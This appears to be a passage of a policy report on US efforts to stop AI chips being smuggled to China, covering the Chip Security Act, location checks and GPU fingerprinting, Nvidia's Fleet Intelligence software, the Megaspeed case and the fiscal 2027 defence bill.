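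Searching for hidden owners is the method most relevant to Megaspeed. The company's ownership changed after the relationship began, so one search at the start would not have been enough, but a search before each sale might have exposed the new owner.

BIS does not have enough staff to do much of this itself. Avellar says its small budget and outdated technology made even existing checks difficult as of July 2026. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice the roughly $191 million it had in 2025, but Avellar expects a gap even if Congress agrees. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2023 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

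BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023 across all the goods it controls. Visiting 500 foreign data centres once a quarter would take 2,000 checks a year for AI chips alone. The Commerce Department had the same problem in 1998, when it checked only 27% of the supercomputers on its list.

Avellar therefore wants private companies to do more of the checking. Exporters could run the checks as a condition of a licence, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would help most in places that BIS officers rarely reach. But an auditor paid by the exporter may not want to find missing chips, so BIS would need to choose the sites and repeat some of the visits.

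### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press argued that tracking chips in real time would need vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification, none of which exists on the necessary scale.

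The second argument applies to a stricter system than the bill requires. The bill lets the Commerce Department decide how often chips are checked, and a monthly ping or a yearly audit is not real-time tracking. There is also direct evidence that the technology works. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites demonstrations of timing checks on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration doesn't show how often the checks would fail across millions of chips, but that uncertainty would be a reason to introduce them gradually.

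Nvidia may have agreed in private that it could implement chip tracking. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's response was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview.

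Foster supports the bill, so his account of a private conversation is fairly weak evidence by itself. It became more credible on November 30, when Nvidia said it would require some customers to use its own location software. The more serious doubts now are about whether such software is accurate and secure.

### Back doors and new weaknesses

Nvidia's slogan against back doors, kill switches and spyware has become the best-known argument against the bill. Supporters say the slogan misdescribes the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

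That overstates the clause a little. It says that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require features that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a set area). Nvidia could therefore comply with the Act without building a kill switch. But the clause does not forbid Nvidia from building one, and the Act leaves the department's powers under other export laws unchanged. The clause therefore offers only limited reassurance to a foreign buyer who fears what a future American government might demand.

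Even a simple location check adds software that an attacker might exploit. Huizenga's text requires the department to study whether further checks would create new vulnerabilities, and to prioritise reducing risks to cybersecurity and confidentiality. CAIS Action Fund points out that data centres that stay off the internet for security could use audits instead of pings.

Nvidia has also disputed that chips need special treatment. CAIS Action Fund quotes it as saying that commercial chip sales are no more of a security threat than "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks". These are odd examples to use against tracking, because pickup trucks have vehicle identification numbers and registered owners, and countries keep registers of their airliners.

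### Lost sales

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Companies fear that foreign customers will buy other chips if American ones come with monitoring. The weapons laboratories and computer companies that GAO consulted in 2000 had the same worry about tags on supercomputers.

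Huawei is the most obvious alternative supplier, but its production is limited, and most buyers outside China still prefer Nvidia. Until that changes, few customers will give up Nvidia's performance to avoid a monthly ping. The argument will become stronger if Chinese chips catch up and China exports them in large numbers. The waiver in the Chip Security Act is meant for this situation.

Tracking could also increase sales in some countries. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. If location checks reduced the risk of diversion, BIS would have a reason to approve sales more readily in countries such as Malaysia, where chip sales have needed licences since November 2026. The department would only make recommendations, however, so a company that installed the checks could not count on easier licences.

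### False confidence

A tracking system could do harm if officials trusted it too much. For example, a ping would not show that a Chinese company was renting a GPU in Singapore.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler with physical access to a GPU might also break the check by extracting the GPU's key. They propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware, an idea that Sastry and colleagues had raised in 2024. Tee and Happel's prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a system for millions of chips would need much more testing.

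Supporters of tracking reply that a check can be useful even if a skilled smuggler can defeat it. Avellar judges a check by whether it makes evasion more expensive. Feldgoise expects location checks to help BIS mainly by providing leads, and investigators can use a lead even if some smugglers escape notice.

This is a good answer if BIS treats a failed check as a reason to investigate and a passed check as weak evidence of compliance. Relaxing other controls because chips passed their checks would be dangerous. Sellers should still find out who owns their customers, and BIS should still visit sites whose chips always respond on time.

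### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress considered the bill, Nvidia developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, often called "neoclouds", would have to use it. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

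Fleet Intelligence lets customers confirm the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a GPU uses its built-in key to sign a report about itself. Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin GPUs. The H100 demonstrations suggest that timing checks could also work on older chips, so Nvidia may have chosen not to support those chips.

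The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If each were as fast as a B200, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the world's stock. Nvidia says the number is growing, but it has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse.

Choosing foreign neoclouds makes sense because Megaspeed was one. If Megaspeed had run the software on all its GPUs, Nvidia could have compared the number reporting with its sales records and noticed a large gap without sending anyone to count them. But a company that no longer had all its GPUs might run the software on the remaining ones and say the rest were in storage. Nvidia would have to demand an explanation and stop selling to the company if it didn't get one. Nvidia would also have to account for GPUs the company bought from other Nvidia customers.

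Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery and will apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide. It is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses the risks of products and customers. On November 17, the board set up a committee on national security and export controls.

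These changes give more people inside Nvidia the job of finding diversion. However, the company will still be checking its own sales, and it has not promised to send BIS the tracking data outside an audit. A legal requirement could make Nvidia send that data, and it would also bind AMD and other chipmakers.

### Megaspeed and the December hearing

Nvidia made these announcements three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling and Megaspeed. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

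Lawmakers also wanted to know about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. In his written testimony, Huang admitted he had been unfaithful to his wife, but said he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or believed she was a spy. He added that the US government had never given him an intelligence briefing about her.

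Huang dismissed reports of diversion in May 2025, pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He also said that buyers monitored themselves very carefully. The weight of a rack was never much of an obstacle to smugglers who used ordinary freight companies. At the hearing, Huang admitted that smuggling was happening and blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain.

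Huang defended Nvidia by testifying that, to his knowledge, it had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it thought was diverting them or would do so. This is consistent with reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, since staff may have acted on suspicions that Huang did not share. But when nobody has to check for diversion, much depends on what the seller knows. Officials enforcing the 1996 supercomputer rules had the same difficulty. If sellers had to report failed location checks, they would find it much harder to say that they had no reason for suspicion.

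Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own and offered to share information with the government. Nvidia had already said it supported putting BIS's remote-access rules into law.

### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Even if an early draft includes it, lawmakers could still remove it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded them to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

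The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a final text. They were willing to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, but needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott approved them on December 3, the day of Huang's hearing. His was the last approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

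The final House text of the defense bill came out on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it would require businesses to track their chips. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and tell the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Negotiators also included a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

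On December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final defence bill but not yet law. The House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the bill. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days.

If the president signs the bill at the end of December and the deadlines in Huizenga's June text still apply, the Commerce Department will have to report its preferred methods to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of the year. It would also have until the end of 2028 to assess whether stronger checks are needed, and up to two more years to require them, by which time chips on sale today could be several generations old.
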